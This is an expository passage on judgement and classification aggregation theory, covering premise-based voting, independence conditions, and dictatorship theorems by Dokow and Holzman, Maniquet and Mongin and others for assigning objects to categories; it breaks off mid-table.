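Kretz and Puppe also doubt whether the oligarchies in Gibbard's theorem are really independent. Suppose the group accepts an alternative unless there is another on the menu that everyone prefers to it. With Ann's and Bob's rankings above, it accepts *b* from the full menu, because neither *a* nor *c* is better than *b* for both of them. If Bob changes his ranking to *c*, *a*, *b*, both prefer *a* to *b*, and the group no longer accepts *b*. Its answer on whether to choose *b* from the full menu has changed, even though neither Ann nor Bob chose *b* from that menu before or after Bob's change.

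This objection depends on a version of independence stricter than Arrow's. Arrow's condition lets the choice from a menu depend on how people rank all the alternatives on it, and the rule satisfies that condition.

### Premises, conclusions and the order of voting

The remaining option is to let the group's answer on one issue depend on people's views on other issues. The court can then choose among several procedures. The judges' views on the contract, the breach and liability were (1,1,1) for Judge 1, (1,0,0) for Judge 2 and (0,1,0) for Judge 3.

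The defendant loses under premise-based voting but wins under conclusion-based voting, in which the court votes only on liability. Conclusion-based voting also leaves the premises undecided, so the court gives no reasons for its verdict.

Premise-based voting violates independence. If Judges 2 and 3 switch to (0,0,0), no judge changes their view on liability, but the defendant now wins because neither premise has a majority.

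The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in work that List cites, also compare the two procedures by how often they lead to the right verdict. Suppose each judge is right about each premise with probability 0.7, and all these judgements are independent. If the defendant really is liable, the probability of a correct verdict is 0.61 under premise-based voting and 0.49 under conclusion-based voting. If there was a valid contract but no breach, the probability of wrongly holding the defendant liable is 0.17 under premise-based voting and 0.11 under conclusion-based voting. The better choice therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse.

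Sequential voting takes the propositions in a fixed order. The court decides each by majority unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer. Everything then depends on the order:

| Order | Result | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach first, in either order | 1 1 1 | On liability |
| Contract and liability first, in either order | 1 0 0 | On the breach |
| Breach and liability first, in either order | 0 1 0 | On the contract |

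A presiding judge who sets the order of the issues can decide whether the defendant wins and, if so, on what ground. The judge has this power only when the majority's answers conflict, because consistent answers give the same result in every order.

Distance-based rules need no order. They choose the feasible evaluation that disagrees with the judges' answers in the fewest places, counting every judge and every issue. For the three judges, the totals are:

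| Possible result | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 0 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 0 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three judges' own evaluations tie, so the court still needs a way to break ties. In larger courts, the sizes of the majorities usually matter. If three of seven judges hold (1,1,1), two hold (1,0,0) and two hold (0,1,0), five accept each premise and only four reject liability. Overruling those four overrules the fewest judges, so the defendant loses. If the three groups instead have one, three and three judges, only four accept each premise while six reject liability, so the defendant wins, though the rule does not determine which premise to reject. Premise-based voting holds the defendant liable in both cases.

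For rankings, the distance-based rule is called Kemeny's rule. The Borda count also has a counterpart, which Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker (2016) developed in *Aggregation of binary evaluations: a Borda-like approach*.

### Why these rules reward strategic voting

Premise-based voting gives Judge 2 a reason to be dishonest. Judge 2 thinks that the contract was valid but that the defendant did not break it, so the defendant should win. If all three judges vote honestly, the defendant loses. But if Judge 2 claims that the contract was invalid, only Judge 1 still votes that it was valid. The defendant then wins, as Judge 2 wanted, but the court also finds that the contract was invalid, which Judge 2 believes is wrong.

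Whether this is a gain depends on what Judge 2 cares about. A judge who cares mostly about the verdict can gain by lying, but one who cares only about the findings on the premises cannot, because the court decides each premise by a separate majority vote.

The same problem affects every rule that violates independence. Suppose each person answers some issue the same way in two profiles, but the group's answer differs between them. Replacing one person's evaluation at a time turns the first profile into the second. At some step the group's answer changes, even though the person whose evaluation is replaced, say Ann, gives the same answer on the issue before and after. One of the two group answers disagrees with hers. If her honest evaluation produces that answer, and she cares most about this issue, she gains by submitting the other evaluation.

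A failure of monotonicity gives people a more direct reason to lie. If the group's answer changes from yes to no when Ann switches from no to yes, she can get the group to answer yes by saying no, even if she believes the answer is yes.

Nehring and Puppe's theorem on generalised single-peaked preferences includes the converse, that nobody can gain by lying if the rule is independent and monotone. On a totally blocked set, these conditions leave only dictatorships if every feasible evaluation can win. Any group that avoids a dictator by giving up independence must therefore accept that some members will sometimes have reason to misreport their views. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. Judge 2 could gain by lying only because one vote decided the contract question, and had to know how the others would vote.

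### Independence for simple claims only

Much of the criticism of independence concerns compound propositions, such as the court's verdict on liability. Mongin's 2008 theorem therefore requires independence only for simple propositions, such as *p* and *q*, so the group may derive its view of a compound proposition from its views on the simple ones. Unanimity, however, must hold for all propositions, including compound ones. On an agenda with enough compound propositions, only dictatorships still meet these conditions.

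An agenda with three simple claims, *p*, *q* and *s*, and every conjunction that settles all three, such as "*p* and *q* but not *s*", shows how the weaker condition can be enough. If nobody holds a certain combination of answers, everybody rejects the matching conjunction, so by unanimity the group must reject it too. The group's combination is therefore always one that somebody holds. Because the simple claims are logically unconnected, any three coalitions can each support a position on a different claim. If all three coalitions win, somebody must hold all three positions and so belong to all three coalitions.

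If a coalition *S* wins for some position on *p*, the people outside *S* cannot win for either position on *q* or *s*, because they share no member with *S*. Whenever they lose for a position, *S* wins for the opposite one, so *S* wins for both positions on *q* and *s*. The same coalitions therefore win for every position, and exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins. If *S* and *T* both won but their overlap lost, the people outside the overlap would also win. But nobody belongs to all three of these coalitions, so the overlap must win. The rest of Saporiti's proof leads to a dictator.

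With an odd number of voters, premise-based voting can overturn a unanimous judgement only if there are at least three simple claims. If there are two, the majorities that decide them share a member, so somebody holds the resulting combination. Three majorities may have no member in common. In List and Pettit's example, three employees each rejected a different one of the three reasons for giving up their pay rise, so all of them opposed the sacrifice. Each reason still had majority support, so premise-based voting would make them accept the sacrifice.

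A defender of premise-based voting can reply that this unanimity deserves little weight, because each employee objects for a reason the other two think is mistaken. But it is hard to explain to three people why the company they own should do something none of them wants. Mongin's theorem shows that, on rich agendas, a group that has no dictator and decides simple claims separately cannot avoid this conflict.

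### Arguments about independence

Dietrich and List say that independence reflects a "local" notion of democracy, in which the group's view of a proposition should depend on its members' views of that proposition. Referendums work this way. A voter who opposes a new tax expects that vote to count against the tax, however they vote on the other questions. Together with monotonicity, independence also removes voters' reason to lie about their views, and it keeps the decision on one proposition from changing when somebody adds or removes others.

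Kretz and Puppe defend it as a principle of economy, since the group needs to collect only the information relevant to the choice it is making. They find this convincing between menus but less so within one. If a department is choosing from three candidates, it seems reasonable to let the decision on one depend on how much support the other two have. They therefore also consider a weaker condition, which lets the choice from a menu depend on everything people would choose from that menu. Approval voting, which picks the alternatives the most people find acceptable, satisfies this condition.

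However, approval voting can violate contraction. In Condorcet's profile, each of the three alternatives is one voter's favourite, so approval voting accepts all three from the full menu. From each pair, it accepts only the alternative that two of the three voters prefer, so every alternative is rejected from one of its pairs.

They also argue that critics blame independence for difficulties that have other sources. Arrow's own condition concerned the choice from a single menu. The Borda count meets it if the group recalculates the points for each menu, using only the alternatives on offer. Suppose that two voters rank *x*, *y*, *z*, two rank *z*, *x*, *y*, and three rank *y*, *z*, *x*. On the full menu, *y* wins with 8 points, against 7 for *z* and 6 for *x*. When only *x* and *y* are available, *x* wins by four votes to three. Removing *z* therefore changes the winner from *y* to *x*, which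 violates contraction, but the group never uses opinions about alternatives that are not on the menu. On this view, the requirement that choices from different menus be consistent with one another rules out the Borda count.

That defence does not apply to the court, because the court has all three propositions before it at once and the law connects them. Critics such as Dietrich and Mongin conclude that the court should be free to consider them together.

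## Classifying objects into three or more categories

So far, a committee choosing one of three candidates for a post has faced three yes-or-no issues, one for each candidate, and in that form it has a dictator. It could instead treat the appointment as a single issue, "who gets the post?", with three possible positions. Because there is only one issue, independence doesn't exclude any voting rule, and the committee can appoint whoever has the most votes.

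Suppose three of seven members support *a*, two support *b* and two support *c*, so *a* wins. If the supporters of *c* switch to *b*, then *b* wins by four votes to three. This violates the yes-or-no form of independence, since the decision on *a* has changed although the same three members support it. It does not violate the single-issue form, because two members have changed their answers to that issue.

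The weaker demand is the natural one for classifications. It lets the group's decision about an object depend on where everyone puts that object, including how the people who reject one category divide among the others. The theorems for yes-or-no issues do not show whether a rule that uses this extra information can avoid a dictator. Their proofs also divide people into those who hold a position and those who hold the opposite one, but with three categories, a coalition that prevails when everyone else chooses one rival category may fail when everyone else chooses another.

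### Dokow and Holzman's theorem for several positions

Dokow and Holzman (2008), in *Aggregation of Non-binary Evaluations* (published in 2010), studied the general problem, in which an evaluation still has one entry for each issue but each entry can be any of several positions. Besides independence, they require supportiveness, which means that the group's position on an issue must be one that some individual holds. This is equivalent to unanimity when there are two positions, but stronger when there are three. If Ann chooses *a* and Bob chooses *b*, unanimity would let the group choose *c*, but supportiveness would not.

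Supportiveness makes it possible to reuse the yes-or-no theory. If everyone limits themselves to the same two positions on each issue, the group must do so too, and it faces a yes-or-no problem with its own minimal infeasible combinations and conditional entailments. One feasible set contains many such sub-problems.

In the entailment graph, each point is now a choice between two positions, such as "*u* rather than *u*′ on issue 1". An arrow leads from there to "*v* rather than *v*′ on issue 2" if, in some sub-problem that offers just these two pairs on the two issues, *u* conditionally entails *v*. The theorem uses two conditions, which Maniquet and Mongin, in *Judgment Aggregation Theory Can Entail New Social Choice Results*, define as follows:

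- The feasible set is totally blocked if a path of arrows leads from every such choice to every other.
- It is multiply constrained if some sub-problem has a minimal infeasible combination of at least three positions. This sub-problem may offer more than two positions on an issue.

If there are at least three positions and the feasible set meets both conditions, every independent and supportive aggregator is a dictatorship.

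Total blockedness is also necessary. Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos (2016), in *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue*, prove that a set is totally blocked exactly when every independent and supportive rule for two people is a dictatorship. Suppose two examiners grade the draft and the final version of an essay as poor, fair or good, and the final version may not get a lower grade than the draft. They can adopt the lower of their two grades for each version. Since both examiners' grades meet the requirement, the adopted grades do too. This rule has no dictator, so the set of allowed grade pairs is not totally blocked.

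A problem can force a dictator without being multiply constrained. Some problems with only two issues do, even though two issues cannot produce a minimal infeasible combination of three positions. Dokow and Holzman found the exact conditions that force a dictator when every issue has three positions. The general characterisation came later and uses algebra.

### Jobs for different people

Suppose a club must choose a chair, a secretary, a treasurer and an editor from at least four candidates, and nobody may hold two jobs. Each job is an issue, and the candidates are the possible positions on it. Dokow and Holzman illustrate their theorem with assignments of this kind, which are called injective.

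The ban on holding two jobs produces all the arrows one needs. Here is a path from a choice to its own reverse:

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ann rather than Bob as chair | Carla rather than Ann as secretary | Ann cannot hold both jobs. |
| Carla rather than Ann as secretary | Ann rather than Carla as treasurer | Carla cannot hold both jobs. |
| Ann rather than Carla as treasurer | Bob rather than Ann as chair | Ann cannot hold both jobs. |

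Similar paths connect all other choices, so the set is totally blocked.

It is multiply constrained, as an example shows. Suppose the chair can be Ann or Dan, the secretary Bob or Dan, the treasurer Carla or Dan, and the editor Ann, Bob or Carla. If Ann, Bob and Carla take the first three jobs, nobody is left to be editor. If any one of them gives up their job to Dan, that person can become editor. The three appointments are therefore a minimal infeasible combination.

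This is enough to prove that the club has a dictator. As with yes-or-no issues, a coalition that wins at the start of an arrow also wins at its end. For example, if *S* wins for Ann against Bob as chair, it also wins for Carla against Ann as secretary, because supportiveness requires the secretary to be Carla or Ann, and Ann is already chair. The same coalitions therefore win every contest between two candidates for any job, and for any coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both.

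Any two winning coalitions must have a member in common. If *S* and *T* were winning coalitions without a common member, this profile would make Ann both chair and secretary:

| | Chair | Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Members of *S* | Ann | Carla |
| Members of *T* | Bob | Ann |
| Everyone else | Bob | Carla |

The argument needs three candidates, and it rules out anything like a parity rule, under which several people can each win alone.

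Now suppose that a winning coalition consists of two separate parts, *T* and *U*, and that neither part wins by itself:

| | Chair | Secretary | Treasurer | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of *T* | Dan | Bob | Carla | Ann |
| Members of *U* | Ann | Dan | Carla | Bob |
| Everyone else | Ann | Bob | Dan | Carla |

*T* loses, so Ann becomes chair. *U* loses, so Bob becomes secretary. *T* and *U* together win, so Carla becomes treasurer. The editor must be someone whom a member proposed, but all three already have jobs. One of the parts must therefore win. As in the yes-or-no proof, repeated division leads to one person, *d*, who wins alone. Every winning coalition overlaps with {*d*} and so contains *d*, and every coalition that contains *d* wins because its complement loses.

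So far, *d* decides only contests between two candidates. Suppose members propose three or more people as chair, *d* wants Ann, and the club chooses Bob. Suppose also that everyone who wants Bob as chair wants Carla as secretary, and everyone else, including *d*, wants Bob as secretary. Only two people are proposed as secretary, so *d* decides and Bob gets both jobs, which is impossible. The club must therefore always follow *d*. Dokow and Holzman prove a corresponding step for every totally blocked set.

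With three jobs, the set is not multiply constrained, because if each pair of appointments is permitted, all three are permitted together. Maniquet and Mongin note that Dokow and Holzman used another of their own theorems for three jobs and three candidates. *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (Szegedy and Xu, 2015) shows that unanimity can replace supportiveness in this problem. If there are at least two jobs and at least as many candidates as jobs, every independent and unanimous rule is a dictatorship, except when there are exactly two candidates and two jobs.

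### No category left empty

Many classifications are surjective: a category can contain several objects, but none may be empty. Maniquet and Mongin mention draft boards that must send some conscripts to every service, committees that divide research proposals among referees so that each gets some, and countries that sort their population by religion or ethnicity. In these examples, the individuals and the group use the same named categories, and neither may leave a category empty.

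Deciding each object by majority can violate this requirement. Suppose three members of a draft board assign four conscripts to the army, the navy and the air force:

| | Conscript *w* | Conscript *x* | Conscript *y* | Conscript *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | air force | navy | army | navy |
| Member 2 | army | air force | army | navy |
| Member 3 | army | navy | air force | navy |
| Majority | army | navy | army | navy |

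Each member sends somebody to the air force, but the majority sends nobody there.

Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, prove that every independent and unanimous aggregator is a dictatorship if there are at least three categories, there are at least as many objects as categories, and no category may be empty. Kasher and Rubinstein had already proved this for two categories, in their theorem on lists of Js, when the objects are the voters themselves.

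The oligarchic rules that work for partitions fail here because the categories have names. When the oligarchs disagree about whether two plants belong together, the group can separate the plants and still have a partition. But each conscript must be assigned to a particular service, so if one oligarch chooses the army and another chooses the navy, the group cannot classify the conscript by relying only on what the oligarchs agree on.

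### The first derivation

Maniquet and Mongin first derived most of this theorem from Dokow and Holzman's in a 2014 working paper. They wrote it partly to show that judgement aggregation could yield new results in social choice, since until then it had mostly reproduced known ones such as Arrow's theorem.

Dokow and Holzman's theorem assumes supportiveness, and Maniquet and Mongin wanted to assume only unanimity. They show that for surjective classifications, independence and unanimity together imply supportiveness. Suppose that in some profile the board sends *w* to the navy although no member proposes this. Leave everyone's view of *w* unchanged, but let all members send *x* and *y* to the navy. Each member then sends *z* to the service that is still empty in their own classification:

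| | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | army | navy | navy | air force |
| Member 2 | air force | navy | navy | army |
| Member 3 | army | navy | navy | air force |
| Board | navy | navy | navy | army or air force, but not both |

By independence, the board still sends *w* to the navy, and by unanimity it also sends *x* and *y* there. Only *z* is left, and one conscript cannot fill both the army and the air force.

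The same construction works for *m* objects and *p* categories. Everyone puts *m* − *p* + 1 other objects into the category that nobody chose for *w*. Each person has *p* − 2 objects left, exactly enough to fill their remaining empty categories. The group has put *w* and the *m* − *p* + 1 others into one category, so it has *p* − 1 categories to fill with *p* − 2 objects.

It remains to check the two conditions on the feasible set. Let these services be available to the four conscripts:

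| Conscript | Services available |
|---|---|
| *w* | navy or army |
| *x* | navy or air force |
| *y* | navy or army |
| *z* | army or air force |

If *w*, *x* and *y* all join the navy, *z* cannot fill both of the other services, but if any one of the three instead joins the other service available to them, *z* can fill the remaining one. The three navy assignments are therefore a minimal infeasible combination, so the set is multiply constrained.

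The same combination gives an arrow: if *y* is in the navy, sending *w* to the navy rather than the army entails sending *x* to the air force rather than the navy. Maniquet and Mongin combine such arrows into paths between all choices, which makes the set totally blocked.

If there are as many objects as categories, each category receives exactly one object, so the problem is the same as filling jobs when there are as many candidates as jobs. The set is then multiply constrained if there are at least four objects. The derivation therefore did not cover the case of three objects and three categories, which Dokow and Holzman had settled separately.

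Maniquet and Mongin proved the published theorem by working directly with winning coalitions and showing that these shrink to a single person. Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues (2023) report in *Classification aggregation without unanimity* that others have reached the result in different ways. Dietrich proved an equivalent theorem in 2015 using yes-or-no issues and a new version of independence, and Ulle Endriss and Umberto Grandi derived the result from a theorem about combining graphs.

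Fioravanti, Kurata and Stamatis (2026) show in *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* that the theorem, like Arrow's, fails when there are infinitely many individuals. In that case, one can choose the winning coalitions so that the intersection of any two is also winning, exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins, and no individual belongs to every winning coalition. Since there are only finitely many ways to classify the objects, exactly one classification is supported by a winning coalition, and the group can adopt it.

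### Replacing unanimity with citizen sovereignty

Cailloux and colleagues (2024) examine how much of the theorem depends on unanimity by replacing it with citizen sovereignty, which requires only that every object can be placed in every category under some profile. Some such condition is necessary, because a rule that always returns the same classification satisfies independence.

They prove that if there are at least two categories and more objects than categories, every independent and citizen-sovereign aggregator is a dictatorship up to a renaming of the categories. For some person *d* and some fixed permutation π of the categories, the group puts each object into π(*c*), where *c* is the category that *d* chose for it. For instance, the board might send *d*'s choices for the army to the navy, *d*'s choices for the navy to the air force, and *d*'s choices for the air force to the army.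 If *d* leaves no category empty, the renaming doesn't either, so the result is always feasible.

Unanimity rules out relabelling the categories, so Maniquet and Mongin's theorem follows whenever there are more objects than categories. Cailloux and colleagues compare this with the relation between Arrow's theorem and Wilson's 1972 theorem, which dropped unanimity for preferences. Their proof does not cover the case where there are as many objects as categories. Filmus writes that Dvir Falik and Ehud Friedgut had already settled that case for three or more categories.

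### The pivotal voter

The proof identifies a person whose change of mind changes the group's decision, then shows that this person decides everything. It is easiest to follow with three conscripts, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two services, the army and the navy, each of which must get at least one conscript.

Suppose that every member sends *x* and *y* to different services. Each member's classification is then feasible whatever they say about *z*. By citizen sovereignty and independence, the board sends *z* to the army under some opinions about *z* and to the navy under others. If *z* is in the army, *x* or *y* must be in the navy, and if *z* is in the navy, *x* or *y* must be in the army. Since the board's decisions on *x* and *y* are the same in both cases, it must also send them to different services. The same holds for any two of the three conscripts.

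Therefore, if everyone sends *x* to the army, the board's decision on *x* is the opposite of its decision on *y* when everyone sends *y* to the navy. Comparing all pairs in this way shows that the board either follows unanimous opinion on all three conscripts or reverses it on all three. If the board reverses it, we can exchange the names of the services in the board's results, so we can assume that the board follows unanimous opinion.

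Suppose everyone starts by sending *z* to the army, and the members then switch to the navy one at a time. The board's decision on *z* must change at some point, so let *d* be the first member whose switch makes the board choose the navy. Just before that switch, the members before *d* chose the navy, *d* and the members after *d* chose the army, and the board chose the army. If everyone holds the opposite opinion about *y*, the board must send *y* to the navy.

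Combine these opinions about *y* with the opinions about *z* just after the switch:

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members before *d* | either | army | navy |
| *d* | army | navy | navy |
| Members after *d* | either | navy | army |
| Board | army | navy | navy |

Every member uses both services, whatever the others say about *x*. The board sends *y* and *z* to the navy, so it must send *x* to the army. Therefore *d* can send *x* to the army against the wishes of everyone else.

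The same reasoning with the services exchanged shows that some member can send *x* to the navy alone. This member must also be *d*, because two different members with these powers could send *x* to both services at once. So *d* decides everything about *x*, and in the same way some member decides about *y* and some member about *z*.

Suppose a different member, *e*, decided about *y*. Let *d* send *x* to the army and *y* to the navy, and let everyone else do the opposite. The board would follow *d* on *x* and *e* on *y*, and send both to the army. But every member sends *x* and *y* to different services, so the board must separate them too. Therefore *d* also decides about *y* and, by the same argument, about *z*.

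With more categories, the members agree on the additional objects, which fill the additional categories. The three conscripts serve the same purpose as before. Cailloux and colleagues adapted this method from Ning Neil Yu's short 2012 proof of Arrow's theorem.

### Two objects and two categories

The proof requires a third conscript whose service can vary while everyone assigns the other two to different services. With only two conscripts and two services, there is no third conscript, and the result is false.

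Each member can either send *x* to the army and *y* to the navy or do the reverse, so their opinion about *x* determines their opinion about *y*. The board can decide about *x* by any unanimous rule, but it must then send *y* to the other service. The rule for *x* therefore determines the rule for *y*. Cailloux and colleagues prove that the independent and unanimous aggregators are exactly these pairs of rules.

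Suppose Ann and Bob form the board, and it sends *x* to the army only if both of them want this:

| Ann's choice for the army | Bob's choice for the army | Board's choice for the army |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | *x* | *x* |
| *x* | *y* | *y* |
| *y* | *x* | *y* |
| *y* | *y* | *y* |

The board sends *y* to the army if at least one member wants this. An "and" rule for *x* therefore requires an "or" rule for *y*, and vice versa. For two members there are four independent and unanimous rules, two of which are dictatorships. For three members there are 64, three of which are dictatorships. One of the others is majority voting, which uses the same rule for both objects when the number of members is odd. If most members send *x* to the army, most send *y* to the navy.

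This is also why Kasher and Rubinstein's dictatorship theorem needs a society of at least three members.

Arrow's theorem fails when there are only two alternatives, however many voters there are, because independence applies to pairs of alternatives and there is only one pair. Reducing the number of categories to two does not by itself remove the impossibility for classifications, because there independence applies to single objects. With three objects, the group still makes three separate decisions, linked by the ban on empty categories. The impossibility disappears only when there are also just two objects, since the decision on one then settles the other and the group in effect answers a single yes-or-no question.

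## Ways out for classifications

Maniquet and Mongin proved that a group that classifies each object separately and respects unanimity has a dictator if there are at least three categories and none may be empty. The simplest way out is to let the group leave categories empty. It can then put each object into the category with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed order of the categories. This rule is independent, unanimous and anonymous, and it works even if the individuals must still fill every category.

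### Allowing empty categories

A stricter form of independence rules out plurality voting even when categories may be empty. In *Multinary group identification*, Cho and Ju (2017) consider a society that assigns each of its members to one of three or more groups, as a census does with ethnicity. They require that whether Ann is a J depend only on who considers whom a J, and not on whether people who deny that somebody is a J call that person a K or an L. Plurality voting violates this condition because Ann may be classified as a J if the other votes are split between K and L, but not if they all go to K.

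If nobody's group is fixed in advance, the condition makes each person's group depend on a single opinion. Ann's group could even depend on Bob's opinion of Carla. If there are at least three people and their names must not matter, self-identification is the only rule left, as in Miller's theorem.

The proof divides opinions instead of people. A society of *n* people has *n*² opinions, because each person has a view of everyone, including themselves. A set of opinions wins for Ann if she belongs to a group when exactly those opinions name it. Cho and Ju first show that the same sets win for every group. If one part of a winning set names J, the other part names K, and all remaining opinions name L, then the remaining opinions lose. Ann must therefore be a J or a K, so one of the two parts wins. As in the earlier proofs, repeated division leads to a single opinion that decides Ann's group.

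Cho and Ju defend their condition only in some cases. If a club has ordinary and honorary members, a vote to make somebody an honorary member also seems to support that person's ordinary membership. The theorem also requires that everyone belong to exactly one group. If people may belong to none, versions of the consent rules become available.

However, Maniquet and Mongin point out that institutions often require every category to be filled. Their draft boards are one example, and a charity with a legal duty to appoint a chair, a secretary and a treasurer is another. Such a group faces what they call a "thorny choice" between unanimity and independence.

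### Restricting the profiles

Majority voting on propositions works if one can order people suitably from left to right. Craven (2023), in *Domain Restrictions in the Aggregation of Classifications*, looks for similar restrictions on classifications and finds very little scope for them, whether the classes are unnamed or the categories are fixed in advance.

Majority voting on unnamed classes can give inconsistent results. Suppose an odd number of botanists vote on which plants belong together, and the majority joins *a* with *b* and *b* with *c* but separates *a* from *c*. Any two majorities share a member, so somebody joins all three plants, somebody joins only *a* and *b*, and somebody joins only *b* and *c*. To rule out this result, the botanists must meet a demanding condition for every three plants: either nobody joins all three, or everyone who joins exactly two joins the same two.

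Craven also develops a hybrid model, with conditions on both single objects and pairs. In it, majority-based rules work exactly when each object is eligible for at most two categories. With an odd number of voters, one of two options always has a majority, but a vote among three options can split evenly.

This limit alone does not guarantee that every category is filled. In the draft board example from the previous section, the members proposed at most two services for each conscript, yet majority rule assigned nobody to the air force.

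### Degrees of membership

The draft board could instead divide each conscript's time between services. In that profile, each of the three members sent a different conscript to the air force. The average of their classifications is:

| | Army | Navy | Air force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript *w* | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Conscript *x* | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Conscript *y* | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Conscript *z* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
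| Total | 4/3 | 5/3 | 1 |

The air force now gets the equivalent of one full conscript. In *Fuzzy Classification Aggregation*, Fioravanti (2024) counts a category as filled if its objects' degrees of membership total at least 1. Individuals may also submit fractions, and each object's degrees of membership across the categories must add up to 1. An average always meets both requirements if the individual classifications do.

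Fioravanti proves that for three or more objects, weighted averages are the only rules that satisfy three conditions:

- Independence.
- Zero unanimity: if everyone gives an object degree 0 in a category, so does the group.
- Optimality: if everyone gives a category the same total, so does the group.

If the rule must also be anonymous, only the plain average remains. Optimality makes sense when, for example, all managers agree that a department needs exactly two workers. Without optimality, other rules are possible.

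For each category separately, the result follows from an older theorem about dividing a fixed total. The remaining step is to show that each person has the same weight in every category. Suppose everyone but Ann puts an object wholly into the first category, and Ann puts it wholly into some category *t*. The group's degrees for the object must add up to 1, so the others' combined weight in the first category plus Ann's weight in *t* must equal 1. This holds whichever category *t* is, so Ann's weight is the same in every category. The group therefore cannot give a naval expert more influence over the navy than over the army.

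This seems to conflict with *Liberalism and dictatorship in the problem of fuzzy classification* (Alcantud, Díaz and Montes, 2019), which extended the impossibility to degrees of membership. As Fioravanti explains, Alcantud and colleagues count a category as filled only if some object belongs to it to a degree greater than 1/2. The board's average fails this test because no conscript spends more than a third of their time in the air force. The paper also requires the group's degree to lie between the lowest and highest individual degrees. The result is a "fuzzy dictator", meaning that whenever this person puts an object into a category to a degree above 1/2, the group does too.

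If every object must belong wholly to one category, the two tests coincide, and the only weighted averages left are dictatorships.

### Rights for experts

Sen proved in 1970 that unanimity can conflict with even a small amount of individual liberty. If each of two people has the final say on one private matter, the group must sometimes reject an outcome that everyone prefers. In *Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024), Fioravanti finds a similar conflict for classifications.

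Suppose the editors of a handbook assign papers to chapters, and no chapter may be empty. Ann decides whether paper *x* belongs in the chapter on trade, and Bob decides whether paper *y* belongs in the chapter on labour. They submit these proposals:

| | Trade | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | *y* | *x* |
| Bob and all other editors | *x* | *y* |

All editors agree on the remaining papers and put none of them in the trade chapter, so by unanimity the group does the same. Ann keeps *x* out of the trade chapter and Bob puts *y* into the labour chapter, so the trade chapter is empty. Unanimity therefore rules out even these two narrow rights.

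If Ann and Bob may each choose the chapter for one paper, the result depends on how many papers there are:

| Number of papers | Rights alone | Rights and independence | Rights and unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as chapters | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| One more than chapters | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| At least two more than chapters | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

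When there are only as many papers as chapters, Ann and Bob can choose the same chapter and leave another empty. An independent rule can avoid this if there are at least two more papers than chapters, by letting Ann and Bob place theirs freely and permanently assigning the rest so that they fill every chapter. The editors then have no say about the remaining papers, even when they all agree.

Two people can never both have rights over whole chapters. Suppose a paper can enter the trade chapter only if Ann puts it there, and the labour chapter only if Bob does. If Ann puts only *x* into trade and Bob puts only *x* into labour, at least one of the two chapters must be empty, because *x* can go into only one.

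Fioravanti also proposes a weaker right, which lets an editor put a paper into a chapter but not keep it out, and gives a rule meant to combine two such rights with unanimity. The rule works if there are as many papers as chapters. With more papers and at least three chapters, however, no rule can do this:

| | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | trade | finance | trade | labour |
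| Bob and all other editors | finance | labour | trade | labour |

Ann can put *x* into trade, Bob can put *y* into labour, and the other two papers go where all the editors agree they belong. The finance chapter is then empty, although every editor assigned a paper to it.

### Equal treatment without independence

A group that gives up independence may still want its rule to treat individuals equally (anonymity) and objects equally (object neutrality). Object neutrality means that if two objects change places in everyone's classification, they change places in the result. Cailloux, Hervouin and colleagues (2025) ask in *Anonymous and neutral classification aggregation* when a rule can meet both conditions and still fill every category.

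If there are as many objects as categories, a classification works like a ranking, with the categories as ranks, so a known theorem about rankings applies. For *m* objects, a rule exists exactly when every prime divisor of the number of individuals is greater than *m*.

With three conscripts and three services, a board of six has no such rule. Suppose three members send *x* to the army and *y* to the navy, the other three do the reverse, and all six send *z* to the air force. Swapping *x* and *y* in every member's classification gives the same six classifications, but from different members. By anonymity the result stays the same, and by object neutrality *x* and *y* swap places in it. They must therefore go to the same service, which leaves at least one service empty.

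A board of five does have a rule. It can be built by grouping together all profiles that differ only in the names of the members and conscripts, choosing a result for one profile in each group, and renaming the conscripts in that result to get the results for the others. This fails only if some renaming of the conscripts gives back the same five classifications but changes the result. Such a renaming exchanges two conscripts or rotates all three. Since each service takes one conscript, the renaming changes every classification, so it arranges the submitted ones in cycles that all have length two or all have length three. Classifications in the same cycle must have equal support, because the renaming gives back the same five. The number of members would then have to be divisible by 2 or 3, so this cannot happen with five members.

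Cailloux and colleagues call these rules "rather artificial". The board can at least make them respect unanimity by always choosing a classification that some member submitted. This may no longer be possible if the rule must treat the services equally too. Suppose the five members submit all possible classifications except one:

| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | navy | army | air force |
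| Member 2 | air force | navy | army |
| Member 3 | army | air force | navy |
| Member 4 | navy | air force | army |
| Member 5 | air force | army | navy |

Exchanging *x* with *y* and the army with the navy gives the same five classifications. So does exchanging *y* with *z* and the navy with the air force. The result must stay the same under both exchanges, and the only classification that does puts *x* in the army, *y* in the navy and *z* in the air force. Nobody submitted it, and it sends every conscript to the service with the fewest votes for them.

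### More objects than categories

When there are more objects than categories, Cailloux and colleagues prove only part of the answer. With at least three categories, no anonymous and object-neutral rule exists if the number of individuals has a divisor from 2 to *m*. They construct rules for some other numbers of individuals, and a computer search found a rule in every tested case not excluded by their theorems. They conjecture that a rule again exists exactly when every prime divisor of the number of individuals exceeds *m*.

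The conjecture is false as stated. With two categories, their own search found a rule for three individuals and four objects, although 3 is less than 4. With three categories, a rule can fail to exist even when the condition holds. Their search left open the case of seven individuals, five objects and three categories, and this profile settles it:

| | *v* | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
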